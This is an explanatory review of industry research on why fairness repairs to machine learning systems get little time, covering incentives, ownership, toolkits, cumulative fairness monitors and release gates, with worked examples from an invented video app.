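| Same as for the main language | 230 (23%) | 20 (10%) |
| Somewhat higher | 120 (12%) | 50 (25%) |
| High enough to match the main language's error rate | 30 (3%) | 120 (60%) |

The last option closes the gap for creators, but viewers of minority-language clips would see six times as much unfit material as before. To reduce both kinds of error, the team needs a model that better distinguishes acceptable clips from unfit ones.

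Many US lenders routinely search for fairer models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people about this work, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Lenders test their models for unequal results, and if they find any, many look for an alternative that performs about as well but gives more equal results.

Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. For a model with 40 inputs, this produces 40 alternatives, compared with 780 if every possible pair were removed. A few described building thousands of models with different designs and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the original. Several believed that removing single inputs no longer worked for complex models, probably because the remaining inputs can contain much of the same information.

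Even after finding a fairer model, staff argued about how much performance they could give up. One interviewee from an outside firm described a model that scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separated borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Some modellers rejected every alternative that scored lower, even one at 0.49, a loss of 2%. If a lender lets an ageing model get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining it, the interviewee asked, why couldn't it accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination? The comparison isn't exact, because retraining reverses the loss from ageing but not the loss from choosing a less accurate design. But it suggests that some lenders hold fairness repairs to a stricter standard than routine maintenance.

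Many lenders also keep data on race from the people who build models, so that nobody uses race as an input. At some, the builders can't see the results of fairness tests either. One engineer said testers simply told the builders to change a model, and the builders "wouldn't know how to change it". The two groups then went back and forth without a shared analysis. One lender now gives its builders an automated bias test, but limits how often they can use it so that they can't work out the underlying demographic data.

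Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and the people they did interview may have described their own compliance work too favourably. The interviews also mostly concern changes made to a model before launch. Repairing a live model is harder because people are already using it.

### When a change of wording is enough

Some repairs don't need a better model. Holstein and colleagues describe an image captioning team that found its system calling female doctors nurses. The team traced the errors to imbalances in its training data. Rather than collect more pictures and retrain the model, it replaced both "nurse" and "doctor" in the captions with "healthcare professional".

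This was probably much cheaper than retraining, although Holstein and colleagues don't give the cost. It worked because the vaguer caption was still true and the product could do without the distinction. But captions became less informative for everyone, including people whose jobs the system had described correctly. The model may still associate women with nursing, so the error could return if another feature used its original labels.

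A team can also make a system's mistakes less harmful without making them rarer. Holstein and colleagues call these fail-soft strategies, and 40% of survey respondents said they had tried them, though this presumably counts only those whose teams had attempted a repair. The video app could let a doubtful clip reach the creator's existing followers while it waits for a human reviewer, so that the filter's errors would harm the creator less.

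### Testing the repair on live traffic

Engineers have good reason to be nervous about changing a model that a billion people use. P2 told Yan and colleagues that ready-made methods from academic research carried an unknown risk on a live system: "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster." Testing on past data can't remove this risk for a recommender.

A staged release limits the damage, but it slows down the fairness check. If the team hopes its repair has cut the minority language's error rate from 23% to 13%, it needs about 89 labelled clips handled by the new version to check, by the same approximation as for a fairness alert. If reviewers label 100 acceptable clips a day in that language and the new version handles 5% of traffic, only five of each day's clips count towards the test, so it takes about 18 days. It would take about two days if the new version handled half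 of all traffic.

Engineers can test a filter more safely and quickly by running the new version on every clip without acting on its decisions, then comparing those decisions with the reviewers' verdicts. This doesn't work for a recommender, because engineers can't judge it without seeing how users react to its recommendations.

### Side effects and local patches

A repair can improve fairness measures but make the product worse for some people. One developer told Holstein and colleagues that after changes subtly altered a system, users noticed it was "different in a negative way" for their purposes. In the survey, 71% of respondents said a tool for predicting such effects would be at least "very" useful.

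Users may also object to the repair. A web search team experimented with ways to change the image results for "CEO", which were mostly white men. In user studies, many people were uncomfortable with the company "manipulating" the results and thought it unethical. The team had a reasonable case for showing a wider range of people, but it also had to deal with users' distrust.

Several teams tried to avoid side effects by making many small patches, such as blocking a particular output or censoring responses to certain requests, instead of fixing the root cause. Such a patch can be enough for an isolated mistake, but some patches created new unfairness. For example, a chatbot that refused every question mentioning a certain religion would stop insulting that religion's followers, but they could no longer ask it about their own holidays. The team would then have another complaint to investigate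 and a rule to maintain.

Engineers therefore have to keep checking for bias after the release. P7 told Yan and colleagues that their team kept correcting its model with new data from users, although this risked confirming the bias the team was looking for. For example, a recommender that rarely shows a creator's clips collects little evidence that people would like them.

### Late advice from the fairness team

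Fairness teams that join after release can end up commenting on designs that engineers have already replaced, as happened in Yan and colleagues' study. The engineers valued the feedback, but the two sides didn't always understand each other. P9 had to ask what phrases such as "inductive bias from recommender systems" meant, and the fairness team asked P9 about abbreviations that the project's review documents already explained. When the team warned P7 that part of a model might introduce bias, P7 wanted to know why.

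Legal teams made their decisions much earlier, when engineers were requesting data. P3 found the legal guidelines very clear compared with fairness guidelines, "which we don't really have".

The same fairness advice takes more work to follow after a model is released. An engineer who learns before training that a feature is off limits can leave it out. After release, the engineer has to retrain the model without it, repeat the checks and go through another staged release, and other teams may already depend on the old version. Yan and colleagues saw many cases in which engineers had to change deployed models, and suggest that fairness teams might have caught some of the problems in time if they had helped earlier.

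Earlier review wouldn't make fairness advice as clear as legal advice, though. A lawyer can often say whether engineers may use a feature, but someone reviewing a gap between groups has to judge what caused it and whether it is justified. Some gaps also appear only after people start using the system. The fairness teams might also have given a different account, for instance that nobody invited them sooner.

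### Whether toolkits reduce the work

Free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 could save engineers from writing every fairness measure themselves. In 2022, IBM's toolkit offered more than 70 measures and nine methods for reducing bias. Engineers still have to decide which parts of a toolkit suit their problem.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use two fairness toolkits for the first time. All had encountered fairness issues at work. Before the session, each built a model to predict which pupils needed extra tutoring, using data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese schools. During an hour-long interview, they then explored both toolkits and tried to apply one while thinking aloud.

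Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to work out what a particular measure or choice of sensitive feature would imply. Five of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. This could make the model less useful because, unlike a predicted grade, a simple yes or no doesn't show which pupils need the most help.

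Seven participants tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address, but none considered whether the remaining features might reveal the same information. In the video app, deleting the language label would achieve little if the model could still infer the language from the captions.

People might take more care at work than they would in an hour with unfamiliar software, but the participants said they were short of time at work too. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness issue.

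Experience with fairness toolkits helps practitioners, according to *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 30 practitioners to predict which patients would return to hospital. Twenty had used a fairness toolkit before. The other ten did the task without one, then had a tutorial and used a toolkit on a similar problem. After the tutorial, these ten began to discuss unfair predictions and possible remedies, which they hadn't done readily before. The experienced users said that toolkits sped up their work and helped them explain fairness to business colleagues.

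However, 12 of the 30 participants ran every available measure without considering whether it was appropriate, and accepted a model once certain scores, often chosen arbitrarily, were good enough. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced participants. Since fairness measures can conflict, a team that runs dozens can usually find some that its model passes. The study can't fully separate the effect of the toolkits from that of the interviews, because some newcomers said the discussion had influenced them more than the toolkits had.

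Both studies used exercises instead of live systems, and neither measured how much time a toolkit saved on a whole repair. The 2026 review led by Wesley Deng and Agathe Balayn, who also led the two toolkit studies, finds that more companies have adopted toolkits since 2023 and that practitioners praise them because they don't have to build everything from scratch. It also reports that misuse continues and that toolkits suit recommenders poorly, since recommenders need measures of who gets shown to whom and how this changes as users respond. Toolkits therefore probably reduce the coding in a fairness repair more than the time spent finding the cause, collecting data or testing the result on real users.

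Practitioners who test systems built on large language models have similar problems with ready-made tests. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who check such systems for output that demeans some groups, portrays them less favorably than others or ignores their existence. They wanted to use publicly available datasets and measures but often couldn't. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), also based on 12 interviews, traces the difficulties to the public tests themselves, the demands of workplace practice, the nature of language models and the kind of harm involved.

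The 2026 review adds that practitioners struggle even to define a fair output, because a language model can produce a wide range of text and it is often unclear which groups that text might affect. A team that can't use the public tests has to write its own, as the recommender engineers did, or leave the harm unmeasured.

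## What employers reward and who is held responsible

An engineer who can find several weeks for a fairness repair still has to justify that time to a manager. Time spent on an outage is easy to justify because the on-call rota lists who had to respond and the uptime figure shows whether the response worked. A fairness issue may have no assigned owner and no metric. If goals and performance reviews cover only work that has both, fairness work will come last even in quiet months.

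Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from interviews from 2023 or earlier, so it may not describe current practice. The interviews were usually about responsible AI, which covers fairness as well as concerns such as transparency and privacy. Most interviewees had worked on responsible AI themselves, so they can describe the obstacles in detail but not how often a typical engineer meets them.

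### Work without an owner

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019, including engineers, lawyers and product managers. All did some responsible AI work, and 14 did it alone. One said that bringing up algorithmic fairness at work led to the question "Whose job is this?" Several thought that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority, which suggests that a junior engineer with the same concerns might be ignored.

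Setting up a specialist team doesn't settle who is responsible for fairness work. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners with responsible AI experience at ten organisations between April and June 2022. One managed a central advice programme at a large technology company. Some product teams came to it with a list of possible harms, some came only because they had been told to, and others didn't know it existed.

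*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar gaps. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. This check was very small and informal, and all 11 recommender engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed knew of a fairness team. Awareness may differ between companies, or between engineers and product managers.

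People who know about the fairness specialists may still not involve them. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that there had been no need to consult its fairness team, since a small team couldn't audit every product and ethical issues rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised that part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Other product teams tried to hand all the fairness work to the specialists, who didn't know the models as well as the people who had built them.

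### Launches, targets and promotion

Product managers usually control a team's time and money. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study sometimes had to ask them for part of a project's budget to relabel data or run a fairness evaluation. Few product teams were hostile, but senior managers had set launch dates with investors in mind, and recommendations that threatened to delay a launch met resistance. Teams often consulted ethics workers only after training the model, which made such delays more likely.

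Many companies also choose a "North Star" metric, the main figure every team should improve, such as revenue or monthly users. Employees who want a promotion have good reason to work on that figure. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical video app has six free weeks before a performance review. If a ranking change raises viewing time by 0.5%, the company's tests can confirm the gain. A repair that cuts the error rate for the minority language from 23% to 13% might not change total viewing time, so by that measure the engineer would have achieved nothing.

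Ethics workers could try to justify fairness work in terms of the company's main metric, but it was hard to make a convincing case. One intern at a company that depended on users' engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but never saw proof that strong. A worker in another company's trust and safety department was once advised to get the chief executive to make fairness one of the North Star metrics, which would have "changed everything".

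Most participants in Rakova and colleagues' study also said they lacked measures of what their work achieved, and their employers most commonly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards. That argument is easier to make after a scandal, because a team that prevents a problem has no cost to point to.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, found that most of their participants' organisations left fairness out of annual employee evaluations. They spoke to 23 practitioners with experience of fairness work, from 17 companies. Seventeen gave interviews and 12 attended workshops; six did both.

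Neglect of fairness work can continue for years even if no one opposes the work. A team that spends no time on fairness doesn't measure the gaps between groups, so it has no improvement to report. Its manager has no figure to improve and so sets no goal for fairness, and the next quarter's plan gives it no time either.

A crude score can sometimes get engineers to do fairness work. One product manager in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues began scoring models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without any analysis of fairness or explainability. The manager explained that engineers "just don't like low scores". But an engineer can raise such a score by running an analysis without fixing anything. Another product manager used fairness figures to persuade data scientists but thought the figures lost much of the meaning of fairness.

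### Unrewarded work

Some people do fairness work even when their employer doesn't reward it. Eleven of the 26 practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study volunteered time for it outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations, and some risked their career progress.

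An ML engineer at a small consulting start-up told Deng and colleagues about repeatedly answering the same questions on fairness, then using spare time to write a free crash course for coworkers. The company made the course standard material for new employees. Keeping it up to date sometimes took several major revisions in a week, and managers usually overlooked such effort.

Varanasi and Goyal found that much of the burden of responsible AI work fell on a few self-appointed people, whom one participant called "vigilantes". Others took on the work reluctantly. A product manager at an energy company had been reading about responsible AI out of personal interest and was given the work when a legal requirement seemed likely and nobody else wanted it. Colleagues tended to see these efforts as administrative and tangential to the real work. Two participants gave up their responsible AI duties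 because they couldn't combine such unpredictable work with their main jobs.

User researchers and product managers carried an extra burden because they heard from users first. One user researcher in finance had to tell the team when people used a feature in unintended ways and suggest improvements. The engineers who could change the model didn't always share this work. A research scientist in Deng and colleagues' study described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings, leaving others to turn the discussion into principles the team could use.

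The work also falls disproportionately on people from marginalised groups, according to several of these studies. A woman of colour who worked as an ML engineer told Deng and colleagues that she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness mattered. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study had started a company's AI ethics work and later left because they feared having to become a whistleblower without protection.

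Volunteer fairness work may make employers less likely to provide paid time for it. If someone checks a model for bias in their own time, the manager gets the check without giving up any hours of model work, and may see no need to budget for the next one. The check then depends on a person who could burn out, change jobs or lose interest.

### What makes companies act

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had persuaded companies to do more on responsible AI. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies between July and September 2023, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. All had some insight into how their company set its priorities. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells responsible AI services, and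 the questions focused on past successes, so the answers may make change look easier than it usually is.

The researchers concluded that companies rarely oppose responsible AI but often neglect it when it competes with other interests. Ten participants said it came second to a product's usefulness and financial success. One pointed out that revenue pays the people who would solve the problem. Interest in generative AI made more people aware of possible harms, but one participant said it increased the pressure to build new products even more.

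All 16 participants said fear of bad publicity was a major motive, and several kept lists of other companies' failures to use in meetings. A scandal can give fairness work the urgency it otherwise lacks. But one participant's company was so afraid of criticism that it avoided any fairness measure outsiders might notice. Some companies also worried that a lawsuit, even a weak one, could force them to disclose embarrassing internal documents. Managers with that worry might prefer that engineers not record gaps between groups.

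Five participants said that good economic times had brought more resources, and three described hiring pauses that left people with more to do. A small cut in staff can remove all the time for fairness work. Suppose a team of eight engineers works 320 hours a week, with 120 hours going to operational work, 176 to model targets and 24 to fairness. If one engineer leaves and the company doesn't hire a replacement, the team has 280 hours for 296 hours of operational and model work, which leaves no time for fairness unless managers lower the targets.

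Nine participants said that companies were more likely to adopt changes that took little effort. One described compromising to avoid being ignored: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The engineers in Yan and colleagues' study also favoured easy fixes. A fairness team could therefore have a long record of successes while the hardest problems remain.

Seven participants said that people saw responsible AI as grunt work. One team offered to reduce compliance paperwork for product teams that could show they were addressing responsible AI. Another persuaded teams to delay deployment by a fixed number of weeks and use the time for fairness work. Teams accepted this more easily because they knew when the delay would end. However, Wang and colleagues note that effort does not measure whether the work succeeded for users.

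### Small firms, large firms and regulated industries

The studies described so far drew mainly on large companies. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at start-ups, other small firms, established companies outside the technology industry and a city government, as well as an investor in start-ups. The interviews covered the whole process of building and running models, including bias. People in these organisations generally had more say over decisions than engineers at the largest technology companies, but less money and fewer established ways to test for bias.

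Eleven of the 17 worried about releasing a biased model, but they lacked a method for dealing with it. One called it the biggest business concern for companies adopting machine learning. A pet care start-up trained its model on videos of dogs. Whenever it added data, it retrained the model on the full set, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. A richer company could train several versions and keep the best, but this one couldn't afford to, so it added more varied data only when users' needs made it necessary. A model that recognises people could stay biased for longer for the same reason.

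Start-ups also have to satisfy investors, and two interviewees said teams often used a model's accuracy to do so. Hopkins and Booth warn that this can lead teams to postpone collecting diverse data. Five interviewees relied on users to catch the model's mistakes, although earlier research had found that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. An executive at a health care start-up considered the model's blind spots low risk because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60.

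A small company can still have strong reasons to care about fairness. A participant from a hiring company with fewer than 100 employees told Wang and colleagues that the company wouldn't get customers without the trust of underserved communities and of small businesses that couldn't risk using biased systems. Participants from two much larger companies said that established firms had more room to work on maintenance and social impact. A company's size may therefore affect how much time it has for fairness work more than how much it cares about fairness.

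In finance and health care, customers seemed to press harder. A participant from a bank feared that customers would lose trust in it if its brand were damaged, and another from finance said the industry's slower pace made it easier to include responsible AI. Managers can also weigh the cost of the work against the fines for breaking the law. Black and colleagues describe US lenders routinely searching for fairer models, which suggests that such pressure can make fairness somebody's regular job. But only four of Wang and colleagues' participants came from finance or health care, too few to show how large the difference is.

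Customers can also push in the other direction. One of Varanasi and Goyal's participants worked for a company building a model to automate street lighting. To put safety first, the team wanted to prioritize areas with more crime. The client objected that vandals would keep breaking the lights there and create a backlog of repairs. The proposal went onto the team's list of postponed work, and nobody pursued it.

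### Teams that keep moving

Frequent reorganisations make it harder to keep someone responsible for fairness work. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Specialists who can't order a change depend on colleagues who trust them, and they may have to build that trust again when those colleagues move.

Google has moved its responsible AI specialists at least twice. In 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to be closer to where the company builds models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The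 plan raised concerns inside the company that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports fears of reduced access.

Ninety people is a large team, but it also works on cybersecurity threats, so we can't tell from the number how many people work on fairness. It's too early to know how the move has affected their work. A team in a policy department might gain influence with senior managers but lose daily contact with engineers. Teams that deal with other risks may be unsettled too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI disbanded its group for catastrophic risks in July, though OpenAI disputes this.

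There appears to be no recent count of fairness staff across companies. The 2026 review of 161 studies found that fairness testing had become routine in some companies, so the work may have become more established even where companies keep moving the teams that do it.

### Too little time or too little incentive

Engineers may want to do fairness work but lack the time, or they may have the time and spend it on work that brings more credit. The interviews suggest that incentives matter more than lack of time at large companies. The recommender engineers in Yan and colleagues' study spent more than half their week on model work, which their employers rewarded, and most were neutral about getting more time for fairness. The volunteers are an exception, since they plainly wanted to do fairness work but lacked paid hours for it. At small firms, a shortage of staff and money seems a more plausible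 explanation.

The two explanations also overlap. Managers decide how many people to hire, so an engineer may be short of time because the employer has little incentive to hire more.

Timesheets alone can't show whether time or incentives limit fairness work. Suppose an engineer has 20 hours a week left after operational work and spends 18 on the model and two on fairness. The engineer might need 18 hours to meet the model targets, leaving only two for fairness, or might choose that split because it earns the most credit.

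In the second case, let *m* and *f* be the hours spent on the model and on fairness, and let the total credit be *a*√*m* + *b*√*f*, so that each extra hour of either kind earns less than the one before. The engineer earns the most credit when the last hour of each kind adds the same amount. Then *a*/(2√*m*) = *b*/(2√*f*), so *f*/*m* = (*b*/*a*)². If fairness has a third of the weight of model work, *f*/*m* is 1/9, and the engineer again spends 18 hours on the model and two on fairness.

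The explanations give different results once something changes:

| Change | Fairness hours if time is the limit | Fairness hours if incentive is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Ten more free hours a week | 12 | 3 |
| Fairness work earns twice the credit | 2 | 6.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the contrast suggests looking at the share of the freed time that goes to fairness work, which is all of it in one column and a tenth in the other. Fairness hours rise in both columns after operational work is cut, so a rise alone doesn't show that lack of time was the problem.

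Comparing the hours the same engineer spends on fairness work on and off call would show how much of the problem comes from lack of time, because the rewards stay the same. To test the effect of incentives, a company could add fairness to the performance reviews of randomly chosen teams without changing anyone's workload. It would need to check work records and whether the models' gaps between demographic groups narrowed, because engineers who get credit for fairness hours have a reason to report more of them. A recession wouldn't separate the effects of time and incentives, since it can reduce staff and increase the pressure for revenue at the same time. If neither more time nor more credit made a difference, the obstacle would probably be something else, such as missing data or a lack of authority to change the model.

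## What could secure time for fairness work

An engineer may neglect a fairness issue because nobody has noticed it, because urgent work keeps displacing it or because fixing it earns no credit. Each remedy addresses only some of these causes. A monitor can reveal an issue but doesn't give the engineer time to fix it. Reserving hours for fairness work doesn't help if nobody knows what is wrong, and a legal duty mainly changes what the employer stands to lose. Researchers have tested some monitors on simulated or past data. The evidence for changes in working practice is weaker because most of it comes from interviews about what practitioners would like.

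### Monitors that add up small gaps

The simplest automated monitor checks one period at a time. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool that Narla describes, recalculates fairness measures on each scheduled batch of live data. It sends an alert when the confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the sample, falls outside an allowed range. This can catch a sudden large gap, but it easily misses a small one that persists. If a batch contains 35 labelled clips from a language and the error rate is 13%, the interval runs from about 2% to 24%, which is too wide to distinguish 13% from 10%.

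A cumulative monitor, which statisticians call CUSUM, carries small excesses forward. Each week it takes the running total *S*, adds the latest gap, subtracts a fixed allowance and goes back to zero if the result is negative:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + gap − allowance)

Suppose the filter in the hypothetical video app wrongly holds back 13% of acceptable clips in one minority language and 10% in other languages. The gap stays at 3 percentage points. The team sets an allowance of 1 point for the gap and an alarm at 8 points.

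| Week | Gap | Gap minus allowance | Running total | Cumulative alarm at 8 | Weekly limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | No | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |

The weekly limit of 5 points would never trigger an alarm, however long the gap lasted. But a single week with a 6-point gap would exceed that limit while adding only 5 to the running total, so a team might sensibly run both checks.

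The measured gap varies by chance. If reviewers label 700 acceptable clips a week in the minority language, it typically moves by about one point, and these settings would almost never cause a false alarm. If they label 35, it moves by about five points, and the cumulative monitor would go off roughly every 11 weeks even if the filter treated every language equally.

Doubling the alarm level to 16 would reduce false alarms to about one every eight months, but a real gap of 3 points would take about eight weeks to set off the alarm instead of about four. An alarm based on so few clips is weak evidence at either level, and someone would have to label more clips before changing the model. A team that ran the original settings on 50 groups of this size would get four or five false alarms a week. At two hours each, checking them would take more than a working day.

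Narla tested a cumulative monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. In each, a standard correction was meant to narrow the gap between groups in how often the model made a positive prediction. A simulation then moved the gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor added up only the part of a gap above 11 percentage points and raised an alarm once the total passed 10.

The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. In one of these, the gap had narrowed from 29 points to 19, so an audit that only compared the gaps before and after the correction would have recorded a success. The monitor flagged five more models seven or eight steps into the simulated decline, and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 1 point to nearly 13 but didn't stay high long enough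 to be flagged before the simulation ended. Narla chose the size of each decline and used no live system, so the test shows how such a monitor behaves but not how often real systems become less fair.

Practitioners seem to want monitoring tools that take less work to use. When Naveed and colleagues asked practitioners what the tools should do better, automated setup received 19% of the choices and fairness monitoring 13%. The researchers suggest building fairness checks into the tools that teams already run, so that nobody has to learn and maintain a separate system.

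Somebody still has to respond to the alerts. Paging the on-call engineer at night would be pointless for most fairness issues, since the engineer can rarely fix one overnight. A ticket makes more sense, provided it has a named owner and a deadline, because otherwise the monitor's alerts would just add to the backlog.

### Five months to monitor a hiring system

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a fairness monitor requires. It describes how computer scientists and lawyers worked with staff at InfoJobs, a Spanish job site with more than 10 million candidates, on a way to check whether a system that ranks applicants treats groups differently.

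Europe restricts the use of data such as a person's ethnicity or religion. A job applicant can consent to its use, but regulators doubt that applicants feel free to refuse a potential employer. A proposed design therefore has an independent organisation ask for the information after applicants have learned whether they got the job.

That organisation splits each answer into two numbers. If the code for an applicant's group is 3, it might add a random number, such as 47, and send the employer the total, 50. It then keeps −47 and deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals the group on its own. Software uses secure multi-party computation to combine the two numbers without showing the result to either side, and releases only figures for whole groups. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who answered.

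He and his colleagues tried this on almost 1.8 million applications to 8,429 job offers from the first half of 2024. The calculation took 46 minutes. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from other data staff and a product manager. The data scientist spent most of that time joining data from several live databases, calculating figures in advance so the dashboard would load quickly, and redesigning the dashboard. An engineer with two hours a week for fairness would need about eight years to do the same amount of work.

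The trial was also simpler than the full design. The company itself filled the role of the independent organisation, and it used only data on age and gender, which candidates could already enter on the site. Collecting ethnicity data would have required more legal work and probably a smaller pilot.

Small numbers would also be a problem. The average job offer in the trial attracted about 211 applications. If a tenth of those applicants disclosed their ethnicity, and a tenth of those who did belonged to a particular minority, there would be about two people to compare with the rest. Combining offers produces larger groups but can hide opposite gaps between jobs. If a group does 10 points worse in one job and 10 points better in another, its average gap is zero.

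The company could not use the dashboard as an automatic alarm straight away because suitable limits were hard to set. European discrimination law has no fixed numerical cut-off, and a court may accept a gap that has a good justification or object to a system that passes every numerical test, so people had to interpret the results. He and his colleagues found calculating the figures easier than making sure developers, sales staff and clients read them correctly.

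### Earlier review and clear ownership

Fairness teams that arrive after release often give advice that takes a lot of work to follow. Yan and colleagues propose that these teams join during project planning, meet engineers more often and agree on shared terms with them. They also suggest adding fairness roles inside the technical teams. The engineers they interviewed wanted fairness teams involved earlier, and one of them, P1, wanted "guidelines as clear as those from legal teams".

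Yan and colleagues did not test these proposals. Early review would catch only problems visible in a plan. A small fairness team might also be unable to attend the planning of every project, and would then have to choose which to attend before knowing which ones will cause harm.

Yan and colleagues also want companies to make keeping up with fairness research an explicit part of an engineer's job. This may not be enough, since the engineers they interviewed already had an explicit duty to work on fairness and still gave it little time. Companies would probably also need to set aside hours for this work or give engineers credit for it.

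Naming an owner could help when everyone agrees that a task matters but nobody does it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations how they would adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. The researchers worked at Microsoft and had developed the checklist themselves. Only six practitioners had used any checklist at work, and only four of those had used one about fairness or ethics, so many of the answers were predictions.

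Nearly all participants were unsure who should be responsible. One, a cloud specialist, said "we don't have a clear owner of this" and that the checklist might not develop as a result. Somebody also had to turn broad questions into tasks. Another participant liked a question about who would gain or lose power from a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it.

Many participants wanted to put the checklist into the software they already used to plan and release code. Each item could then become a task with an owner and a due date, like other engineering work. But Madaio and colleagues point out that this software suits tasks that people complete once, while teams have to repeat fairness checks as the model and its users change.

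Whoever owns fairness work also needs the authority to act on a bad test result. A product manager in the study asked who could make the final "Go" or "No-go" decision after such a result, and whether that person should be senior or an expert in fairness. Most participants thought nobody on their team knew enough to approve the work. An owner without that authority can only remind colleagues about fairness work, and they may be busy with an outage or a launch.

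### Fairness limits that block a release

A company can decide in advance that a fairness failure will block a release. Many engineering teams already stop a release automatically if the new code fails its tests, and they could add a fairness test. In the video app, each new version of the filter would have to pass a check on 1,000 stored clips in each language. Engineers would have to deal with any fairness failure before their other improvements could go live, so they would have a reason to do the work, and nobody would have to win priority for it at triage.

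A fixed limit on the gap can block improvements. If the current filter has a gap of 20 percentage points and a new version has a gap of 15, a limit of 5 would block the new version and leave the worse one running. If the rule only said that the gap must not grow, the 20-point gap could last forever. A team could combine the two rules by blocking any version with a larger gap than the current one and lowering the permitted gap each quarter. It would also need an exception for emergency fixes, with someone named to approve it.

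If a rule blocked every release that failed a fairness test, chance failures would soon make engineers resent it. If a team tested 20 languages, each with an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, a version that worked equally well in all of them would still fail at least one test 64% of the time. False alarms would be more frequent in systems that retrain often, as some recommenders do every few hours. The team would need to require stronger evidence of a disparity before blocking a release, or test on more labelled clips. Otherwise, engineers would learn to override the block.

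A model can also meet a fairness limit and still do harm. In a set of consumer loans that Narla examined, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After a fairness correction, the ratio was 0.97, or nearly equal. But the model now predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income group would default, up from less than 4%, when only 20% had. Part of this rise may be due to the method of choosing cut-offs, which changed along with the fairness rule. A lender that checked only the ratio could have approved a model that turned away many more people at every income level. A release limit should therefore cover accuracy and the overall rejection rate as well as the gap between groups.

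For recommenders, the limit would also have to apply during the staged release. The team could stop a new version from reaching more users until there are enough results for each of the main groups, though product managers would probably press for a time limit on the pause.

### Reserved hours and shared releases

Google's limit on operational work protects time for projects but does not determine which projects get that time. A team could instead reserve hours for fairness work alone, though taking those hours from urgent work is likely to fail.

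In the earlier queue, urgent work needed 80% of an engineer's capacity and fairness work needed 10%. The average fairness job took 50 job lengths to finish, and the average urgent job took 5. If the engineer strictly reserved 15% of capacity for fairness, the average fairness job would take 1/(0.15 − 0.10), or 20 job lengths. But urgent jobs would have only 85% of capacity, so they would take 1/(0.85 − 0.80), also 20. Few teams would let outages last four times as long, so managers would probably suspend the reservation the first week that urgent work piled up.

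Taking the hours from model work is more realistic. The invented team that lost one of its eight engineers had 280 hours a week left. If it kept 120 for operational work and 24 for fairness, it would have 136 for the model instead of 176. Managers would have to lower the model targets by almost a quarter, or engineers would quietly use the fairness hours to meet them.

A team could also set up a weekly rota for fairness work, modelled on on-call duty, which works partly because a named person has no other job that week. With eight engineers taking turns, this would use an eighth of the team's time. The person doing fairness work that week should not also be on call. However, a repair lasting 15 working days would pass through three people, so the team would need good notes.

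One responsible AI team negotiated fixed delays before deployment, which suggests that product teams will sometimes accept time reserved for fairness work. But reserved time achieves little if the team lacks data or doesn't know how to use the time.

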